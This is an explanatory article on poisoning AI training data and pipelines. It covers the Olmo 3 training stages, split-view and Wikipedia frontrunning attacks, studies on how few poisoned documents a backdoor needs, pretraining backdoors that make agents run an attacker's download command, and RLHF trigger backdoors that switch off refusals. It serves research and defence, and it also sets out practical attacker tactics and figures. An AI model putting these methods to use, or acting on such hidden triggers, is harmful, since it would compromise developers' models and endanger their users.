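# Attacks on AI training data and pipelines, and phishing as a way in

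## How an AI model is trained and who can change what it learns from

Data poisoning is an attack on an AI model through the material it learns from. Developers create a modern model by running a training program over a very large collection of examples, and the model's behaviour comes from those examples rather than from hand-written instructions. Someone who can add to or alter the collection can therefore change what the model does, sometimes in a way that ordinary tests won't detect. Someone who can edit the training program or replace the finished model file can do the same.

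Some attackers can use their own website to change what a model learns from. Others first have to get into someone else's account. One way in is phishing, which means deceiving a person into giving up a login or key, approving access, or running something harmful. Evidence about how an attacker gains the power to change something is of little use for judging what the change does to the model. Understanding either one starts with how a model is made.

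### From web crawl to release

A training pipeline is the steps, people and machines that turn collected data into a released model. Many developers keep theirs private, but Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage behind a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Ai2 has since announced five smaller models in *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), but *Olmo 3* shows all the places where someone could interfere.

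Most of the raw material came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a nonprofit collects. The team used 104 of its dumps, which held 252.6 billion documents. It added 238 million PDFs that its own crawler had fetched, mostly from academic sites, along with public code from GitHub, research papers, mathematical web pages and Wikipedia.

Simple rules then removed spam, pages that were too short or too repetitive, and anything not in English, which left about 38.8 billion web documents. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier, trained partly on logged chatbot conversations to recognize good text, gave each remaining document a quality score. The team repeated high-scoring documents in the final mix and left out many low-scoring ones. The mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model processes), 76% of them from Common Crawl.

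An attacker would gain very little by posting one page on a thousand sites, because deduplication keeps a single copy. But where two pages were nearly identical, the team kept the one the crawler had visited last, so a slightly altered copy could in principle replace the original. This is an inference from the rule, not an observed attack. Some pages also counted more than others. The pool of mathematical web pages held 34 billion tokens, and the final mix held 152 billion tokens from those pages, so each page appeared in training between four and five times on average.

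Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. For the larger Olmo 3, this took about 45 days on up to 1,024 processors. Two shorter stages followed, one on data richer in mathematics, code and question-answering, and the other on long documents. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of the whole process at roughly $2.75 million, and these three stages used over 90% of the computing. A lab that then found poison in its pretraining data and decided to start again would have to pay most of that cost again.

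Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen datasets, corrects this. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned the reasoning version of the model on about 2.27 million prompts with worked answers. About 83,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Other models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, wrote many of the answers. The fine-tuning data therefore contains text written by strangers and by models that other companies trained.

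The last stage was feedback training, which had two parts. In the first, the model learned from 200,000 pairs of answers to prefer the better one. Some developers pay people to make these comparisons, but this team paired an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and assumed the strong model's answer was better. The second part was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. It used about 105,000 prompts. The grader checked mathematics answers against a reference answer and ran tests on code. For open-ended chat, another language model gave a score between 0 and 1. Anyone who could edit a grader could change what the model learned without changing any training examples.

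To release a model, its developer packages the weights into files and puts them where others can get them. Ai2's November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, points readers to the files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and to companies that run the model for paying users. Others can then train the model further. For an experiment on creativity, *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) fine-tuned the smaller Olmo 3 base model on about 2.15 million examples that Ai2 had also published. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) that people can modify an open-weight model with little outside oversight once they have downloaded it.

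Finally, a business that uses a model often connects it to a document store. When a question arrives, a search program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who edits a document in the store can change the model's next answer without changing its weights.

The table below compares the stages. Ettinger and colleagues document data sources but not permissions, so the last column lists the parties who must have write access (permission to add, change or delete) for each step to work.

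| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who normally has write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages, PDFs, public code, Wikipedia | Hundreds of billions of raw documents | Anyone who publishes online; the crawl's operators |
| Filtering and mixing | Raw documents, filter programs | A mix of 5.93 trillion tokens | The lab's data engineers; publishers of ready-made datasets and classifiers |
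| Pretraining | The mix, training code | A base model | The lab's training engineers; maintainers of the software libraries they use |
| Fine-tuning | About 2.27 million worked examples | A model that follows instructions | Dataset publishers; chatbot users; suppliers of the models that write answers; lab staff |
| Feedback training | 200,000 answer pairs, about 105,000 prompts, graders | A model tuned to score well | The same parties, plus whoever maintains the graders |
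| Packaging and release | Weights, code | Files to download, a hosted service | Holders of the lab's accounts on hosting sites |
| Deployment with a document store | The model, documents, a user's question | Answers | The operator; authors of any document the store takes in |

One poisoned page in Common Crawl can also end up in several developers' models, because their datasets draw on the same archive. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) uses three well-known web datasets, including Olmo 3's, that all derive from Common Crawl. When its developers removed duplicates across their whole pool, they cut 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because of overlap between datasets derived from Common Crawl. Other pipelines involve parties that Olmo 3's did not. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion raw pages that came partly from outside suppliers, whose staff could presumably change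 the data before delivery.

### Poison, triggers and backdoors

In a made-up example, a shop trains a small model to sort refund requests into "pay" and "refuse". The training data contains 10,000 labelled requests, and an attacker wrote 50 of them. Each of the 50 describes a claim the shop should refuse, but is labelled "pay" and contains the odd phrase "copper lantern".

Planting those 50 requests is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. If the attack works, the model has a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the phrase "copper lantern". To measure the result, a tester takes 200 bad claims that the model refuses,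 adds the phrase to each and runs them again. If the model now pays 180 of them, the attack success rate is 90%. The model still sorts requests without the phrase as well as before, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

To reach the same poison rate, an attacker must poison very different amounts of data at different stages of training. Half a percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 30 billion tokens, while half a percent of its fine-tuning set is about 11,000 examples and half a percent of its preference data is 1,000 pairs. The risk from open web data depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or only a certain number of poisoned documents, which is a question for experiments.

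### Attacks during training and attacks on a finished model

The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) whose current edition dates from March 2025. It divides attacks first by when they happen. In a training-time attack, the attacker controls some of the training data, its labels, the model's weights or the training code. In a deployment-time attack, the model already exists and the attacker manipulates what it reads. Prompt injection, which puts hostile instructions into a model's input, belongs to the second group. So does planting such instructions in a document store, because the attacker changes a resource the model uses, not the model itself.

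To use a backdoor, an attacker must poison the training data and then get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. The second step is easy with a public chatbot, because anyone can send it messages. It may be the harder step with a model that only reads a company's internal invoices, unless the attacker picked a trigger that ordinary users will supply themselves, such as a product name.

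Attacks can also be classified by the attacker's goal. Availability attacks make a system useless, integrity attacks make it produce what the attacker wants, and privacy attacks extract information. For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker aims to get around the developer's restrictions. Poisoning can serve several of these goals. It can degrade a model's overall performance, corrupt its answers to a few chosen questions, or make it stop refusing requests that contain a secret word.

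Attackers also differ in what they control. The taxonomy lists control of the source code as a capability of attackers on predictive systems, such as image classifiers, but oddly not on generative ones, although a language model's training code is just as open to editing. Vassilev and colleagues also make a larger, deliberate omission by leaving attacks that resemble ordinary computer break-ins to cybersecurity taxonomies. Their analysis therefore starts with an attacker who already has "training data control" and mostly doesn't cover how the attacker got it.

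Spam is an early example of both kinds of attack. Mail filters of the early 2000s learned from users' own mail which words signalled junk, and spammers responded by padding their messages with ordinary words. One aim was to get a message past a trained filter. The other was to corrupt the filter's training. Each time a user marked a padded message as spam, the filter learned to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam, and it began to send genuine mail to the junk folder. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University in Canada, added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that learned to recognise computer worms, and cite a spam-filter attack from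 2008, but the Dalhousie test looks like an earlier example.

### Outsiders, intruders and the access they use

A spammer can poison a spam filter without a password, because anyone can send an email to anyone. Attackers on language models can also work from outside, by publishing a web page, uploading code or editing an encyclopedia article and waiting for a crawler to collect it. An attacker who opens their own account on a site that admits everybody is still an outsider. Outsiders can't control whether their material is used. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to Olmo 3's final mix, roughly one for every eighty in the raw crawl. A well-written original page surely has better odds than that, because so much of the discarded material was duplicates and foreign-language text, but its author can't choose the stage at which it enters training and may never learn whether it got in.

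Training data can be changed by an intruder using someone else's access or by an insider misusing their own. Either can alter data after it has been filtered, target the small fine-tuning set instead of the much larger pretraining set, or rewrite a grader. They may also leave traces, such as a login from an unusual location or a logged change to a file. A supply-chain attack, which tampers with software, data or models that the target obtains from others, can combine a break-in with the poisoning of public data. For example, an intruder could take over the account of someone who maintains a public dataset and alter the data. To a lab that downloads the dataset, it would look like any other file from the internet.

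What an intruder can do depends on two checks, authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who a person or program is. It relies on a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, a key, or the session cookie that keeps a browser signed in. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. One common method is an access-control list, which is attached to a resource, such as a folder of training data, and states which identities may do what with it. A training job that runs unattended has nobody to type a password, so it presents an API token, a secret string that lets a program use a service with certain permissions. In many systems, anyone who copies the token can do whatever the program can.

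If a phisher captures an engineer's login, the attacker passes the authentication check because the credential is genuine. The access-control list then grants the attacker the engineer's permissions. An attacker with read-only access can steal the training data but cannot poison it from that account. If the engineer has write access, neither check prevents the attacker from poisoning the data.

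## Poisoning data collected from the public web

For years, researchers studied what poisoned data does to a model and mostly assumed that the attacker could get the data in. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to get chosen content into datasets then in use. Neither required a password or much money, and an attacker didn't have to guess which pages a crawler would pick up.

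### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Many image datasets list the web addresses of pictures, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing copies. LAION-400M, published in 2021, contains about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the original sites. A lab may therefore receive a different picture from the one the maintainers saw. Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can lease the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The attacker can't change the captions, but can look for ones that suit the attack and replace their pictures.

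The team checked every domain in ten such datasets, noted which had lapsed and were for sale, and ranked them by price per image. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.6% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity photographs. Newer datasets contain fewer lapsed domains, but COYO-700M, which had taken nearly a year to collect, was vulnerable on the day of its release in August 2022, when $1,000 would have bought domains hosting about 0.1% of its images.

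An attack like this only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domain. To count these downloads, the team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error so that nobody received a tampered image. In six months it saw more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. It then tested the effect on its own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. About 60% of attempts to make the trained model mislabel a particular picture succeeded, as did about 90% of attempts to make an image generator's safety filter reject a harmless picture as obscene.

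Attackers need a different approach for Wikipedia, because its volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it. At the time of the study, the program started on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace. Anyone who knew how long it had taken to reach an article last time could predict the next visit, usually to within about half an hour. In an attack the team named frontrunning, an attacker would edit the article just before that visit, and the edit would stay in the snapshot after editors had removed it from the site.

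The researchers made no edits. Using 18 months of edit records, they cautiously estimated that timed edits to 6.5% of English articles would survive until the copying program reached them. The estimate ignores Wikipedia's account blocks and limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would probably have managed much less. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier targets than the English one.

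Maintainers responded unevenly. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that stop matching when a file changes, and the most popular download program has an option to check them. The check is optional because websites also resize and re-encode pictures for harmless reasons, and a strict check discards those pictures too. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until trusted editors had reviewed it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

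The team also looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison a dataset, and found none. One domain in one dataset fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

An outsider can also simply publish new web pages, and what matters then is how many it would take.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Until 2025, experiments on pretraining usually let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In the training mix for Ai2's Olmo 3, that would be 5.9 billion tokens. If a backdoor requires a fixed percentage of the data, large models are fairly safe from outsiders because their training sets are so big.

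*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as much data, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and ran each setup with three random seeds, for 72 runs in all.

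The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Few attackers would want this result, but researchers can measure it in a base model without fine-tuning it first.

They measured it with perplexity, which describes how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens of a text, then

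perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Random tokens have very high perplexity. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not visibly protect it.

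A poisoned document averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest one at the standard ratio. The attack had the same result on both models, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times as large for the smallest. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest dataset, an attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents.

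For more detailed tests, the team used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (a batch is the group of examples a model processes before it adjusts its weights) and how often those batches appeared, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, the runs had similar attack success rates. Very concentrated poison was less efficient, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments. It made little difference whether the team added the poison a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway or near the end.

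Backdoors also faded when Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison. The models in the 72 main runs never had a long stretch of clean training in which the backdoor could fade, because poisoned documents kept appearing until training ended, which a real attacker can't arrange.

Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the amount of clean data had very little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, with n for the size of the dataset and b for the number of poisoned examples:

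attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

For a success rate of 80%, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the number grows very slowly with dataset size. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same points, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

GPT-3.5-turbo behaved much the same when the team fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. The German backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, had a far bigger effect than the amount of clean data. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

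The team could also train away the German backdoor using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero on Pythia. But the team knew what they were trying to remove, and a developer who has never heard of the backdoor wouldn't know which examples to write.

### From gibberish to commands

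*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that some behaviours planted in pretraining survive a chatbot's later training, but it tested only what the chatbot wrote. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targeted AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. The poisoned agent was meant to run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so a single backdoor could serve many purposes.

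The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the Qwen3 design from the Chinese company Alibaba. It first trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered dataset made from Common Crawl, with poison added. All later training was clean, from fine-tuning on worked examples to reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

The researchers compared two designs for the poisoned documents. In the demonstration design, a document imitates a chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. In the declaration design, a document looks like a changelog, a forum answer or other ordinary text, and states that the trigger calls for the command. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds, across 10,000 topics and dozens of styles.

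They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation, which the attacker would later have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. People who work there type such paths anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the model is in use.

Declarations combined with the file-path trigger worked best. At a poison rate of 0.1% and with 32 attempts per prompt, the finished agent produced the command at least once for 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. On a single attempt, the averages for the same three sizes were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. Results also varied between training runs. Three runs of the 1.7-billion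 model that differed only in their random seed gave rates from 24% to 84% with 32 attempts.

The other combinations were much weaker. With the punctuation trigger, declarations reached 10.5% in the largest model. Demonstrations reached 3.2% with the file-path trigger and roughly zero with the punctuation trigger. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean chat training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but contains nothing that would correct a false claim about how some software works. If they are right, defenders who filter out fake chat logs, which are easy to spot, could still miss false claims written as ordinary technical prose.

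Training on clean data barely changed the strongest backdoor's success rate, which was 92.0% after the first fine-tuning stage and 92.7% at the end. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either. On comparable tasks without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the base models' benchmark scores stayed within a point of an unpoisoned model's.

At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker supplied 100 million of the 100 billion tokens, almost 240 times the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. That is roughly half a million documents, since the document counts given for the lower rates suggest about 200 tokens each. The team also tried 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, and the 4-billion-parameter model still produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. That test used the punctuation trigger, while the 92.7% figure came from using file paths as the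 trigger.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million weights, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Attack works |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Attack works |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file-path trigger | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts |
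| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, punctuation trigger | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts |
| The same | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% of prompts |
| The same | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file-path trigger | 250 | about 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% of prompts |

With roughly equal amounts of poison, the gibberish backdoor worked in every model, while the command backdoor rarely worked. The 1.4% result means that 14 of 1,000 prompts succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. Counting every attempt separately, the success rate was 0.07%. The backdoor was probably real, since the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command. But the exact rates are unreliable, because each of these low results comes from a single run and the smaller dose had a higher success rate than one 20 times as large.

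### Fixed number or fixed percentage

The amount of poison an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, but in the command experiment, all five runs with 250 documents had no effect. The command documents were short, but even 2,500 of them achieved very little. The amount required for any one behaviour might still stay constant as the dataset grows, which is the claim under dispute.

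*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that a backdoor in fine-tuning depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The experiment trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 agent to make hidden tool calls, in 161 runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when poison made up 49% of the training set. Success was common from about 1,000. That threshold is more than ten times the 50 to 90 examples that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, so this was a much narrower test of dilution than the Llama experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

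Some of Hu and colleagues' extra runs fit neither theory. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, including 10 million poisoned ones, responded to the punctuation trigger on 20.8% of prompts. Three models of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as much poison and four times the poison rate, responded on only 0.3% to 9.4%. The 20.8% result may have been a fluke, or the additional clean text in the longer runs may have weakened the backdoor.

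Adding clean examples to poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen the poison, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). In one experiment, an 8-billion-weight model was trained on 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones consisting of number sequences. With batches of up to 64 examples, none of nine runs taught the model to answer in German when the trigger appeared. With batches of 256, the model did so at least occasionally in all three runs, peaking at 2% to 24% of triggered prompts. The number and share of poisoned examples were the same in all these runs. The effect disappeared when general instructions replaced all the number sequences. An attacker therefore can't be sure of the outcome from the number of poisoned documents alone.

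Percentages do matter to someone who wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a clean model) − 1

The damage roughly followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to the poison rate raised to a fixed exponent. A likely reason for the contrast with backdoors is that random junk has to outweigh billions of clean tokens that teach a model how ordinary text works, while almost nothing in the clean data teaches it what to do after a trigger that appears nowhere else.

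False beliefs probably lie between these extremes, and the best-known example comes from medicine. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025), from Eric Oermann's group at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, tested medical misinformation in training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data raised the frequency of harmful completions by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Such misinformation needs no secret trigger, because patients and doctors ask about medicine anyway.

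On a well-covered subject, training data contains many true claims to counter a false one. In The Pile, a large open training dataset, Alber and colleagues found that most mentions of medical concepts came from research articles and abstracts, and that names of specific medicines were among the rarest medical terms. If a false claim's effect depends on its share of the text on that subject, rather than its share of the whole dataset, an attacker may need far less text to plant a lie about an obscure drug than one about blood pressure. This is a guess from the word counts that would be worth testing.

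### From the web into a frontier model

In the gibberish and command experiments, researchers put the poison straight into a prepared dataset, while a real outsider has to get it past a crawler and a series of filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this with comments left under other people's web pages. They multiplied the chance that a page has comments, the chance that a comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the chance that the page then passes the filters.

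Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid spamming real sites, they replaced genuine comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters behind Olmo 3's dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into training, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

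That estimate counts a comment as equal to a document, which favors the attacker. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching the documents' total of 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which would require attempts on more than six million pages. The estimate also leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page. But an attacker can choose promising sites, or publish long articles on their own site instead of posting comments.

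The type of poison also affects how likely it is to reach training. Some developders have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of false claims survived in meaningful form. Gibberish poison is therefore one of the easiest kinds to remove, although it has the best evidence that a small, fixed number of documents is enough. Documents that state a false rule in plain prose would presumably survive more often. Poison placed in advertisements failed completely because the crawler didn't save the advertisements' text.

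Poison that gets through may still lose its effect. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on comments that praised one company over a rival. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest base model favoured that company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 54.0% against 51.3%, and larger models kept less of the effect than small ones. Hu and colleagues, however, found that backdoors survived better in larger models. The two groups planted different things, though. Clean chat examples may well shift a general preference about companies, but they hardly ever include the trigger for a hidden command, so the model has little chance to unlearn it.

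None of these experiments used a model close to frontier size. The largest poisoned model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's training mix is about 23 times larger, and 420,000 poisoned tokens would be 0.000007% of it. The gibberish attack still worked when training data grew 22-fold at the standard ratio of tokens to weights, so expecting it to survive another increase of similar size isn't a wild extrapolation. But the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on over 800 tokens per weight, against at most 40 in the gibberish experiment, and nobody knows whether that much extra training helps a model forget the poison. The leading commercial labs don't disclose enough about their filtering for outsiders to estimate the odds of poison getting through.

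A lab would be prudent to assume that a few hundred long documents are enough to create a simple triggered behaviour if they reach the final training mix. The evidence for a dependable command backdoor comes from about half a million documents in a much smaller dataset. Fewer might be enough, since the team didn't test the file-path trigger in its largest model at any rate between 0.00005% and 0.1%. But at the survival rate for comments, getting half a million documents through would mean posting on nearly 400 million pages. Someone with write access to the finished dataset could add the same documents directly.

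## Poisoning fine-tuning data, human feedback and retrieval stores

The later stages of training use far less data than pretraining, so an attacker can do more with each example. In one fine-tuning experiment, 90 altered examples, few enough for almost anyone to write, made a model answer harmful requests. The command backdoor planted in pretraining took about half a million documents, but the two attacks taught different behaviours, so comparing these numbers doesn't isolate the effect of the training stage.

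Getting poisoned examples into the training set is usually harder. Developers mostly get fine-tuning data from contractors, shared datasets, chatbot users and other models. Organisations have trouble vetting instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source communities, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). An attacker may need a contractor's account or permission to edit a popular dataset, but can sometimes poison the data just by giving chatbot responses a thumbs-up. Attackers can also go through suppliers. Mercor, which provides training data to AI labs, has already had a breach.

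### Instruction data

An instruction dataset pairs requests with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. Someone who can edit the dataset can write both the request and the answer, so they can demonstrate exactly the behaviour they want.

In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, the attacker puts poisoned examples into a public dataset that others download. A typical attack adds 10 pairs, about 3,000 of 171,000 training tokens, to make the model insert the attacker's content whenever it does a certain kind of task. The pairs contain no trigger phrase, so a reviewer can't find them by looking for odd wording.

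In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that switches off refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison an example, they added the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" to a harmful request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole set) gave an attack success rate above 90%, and without the phrase the models still refused almost all harmful requests. The small number of examples needed is consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

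Instruction tuning is rarely the last stage, though. When Sanderson and colleagues then trained the poisoned models on clean comparisons between better and worse answers, the success rate fell almost to zero. Hu and colleagues' command backdoor survived clean training, but the comparisons in Sanderson and colleagues' study were about harmful requests, so the training taught the models to refuse the same requests that the backdoor unlocks.

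### Comparisons between answers

To make a comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these labels to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then trains the chat model to write answers that score well. If r is the score, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

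P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training the reward model means minimising

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful answer, which gives the refusal an 88% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator labels the pair correctly and 2.13 if the annotator flips the label. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label pushes on the scores. The correct label pushes them apart with a strength of 0.12, while the flipped label pushes them together with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much.

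Flipping scattered preference labels wouldn't achieve much, because many honest labels on similar pairs would counteract the flipped ones. An attacker can avoid this by using a trigger word. If every flipped pair contains the word and no honestly labelled pair does, the reward model can fit all the labels by reversing its scores when the word appears.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested this idea by simulating a malicious annotator. They took about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons published by Anthropic, added the word "SUDO" to a random subset of the prompts and swapped the labels on those comparisons. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model then scored the safe answer higher.

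| Share of comparisons poisoned | Safe answer scores higher, no trigger | Safe answer scores higher, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

When the attacker had flipped 0.5% of the comparisons (212), the trigger already made the reward model favour harmful answers more than half the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

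Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the chat model was much harder. In this step the chat model, not the attacker, writes the answers, so the reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the chat model happens to produce one. With a single pass of training, the backdoor appeared in chat models of both 7 and 13 billion weights when 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. A rate of 3% was enough when the team trained for two passes or limited the attack to one topic, such as murder. Where the general attack succeeded, the trigger also made the chat model comply with harmful requests on topics that the training data hadn't covered.

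Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also made the attack easier by assuming that nobody checks the labels and that both steps use the same prompts.

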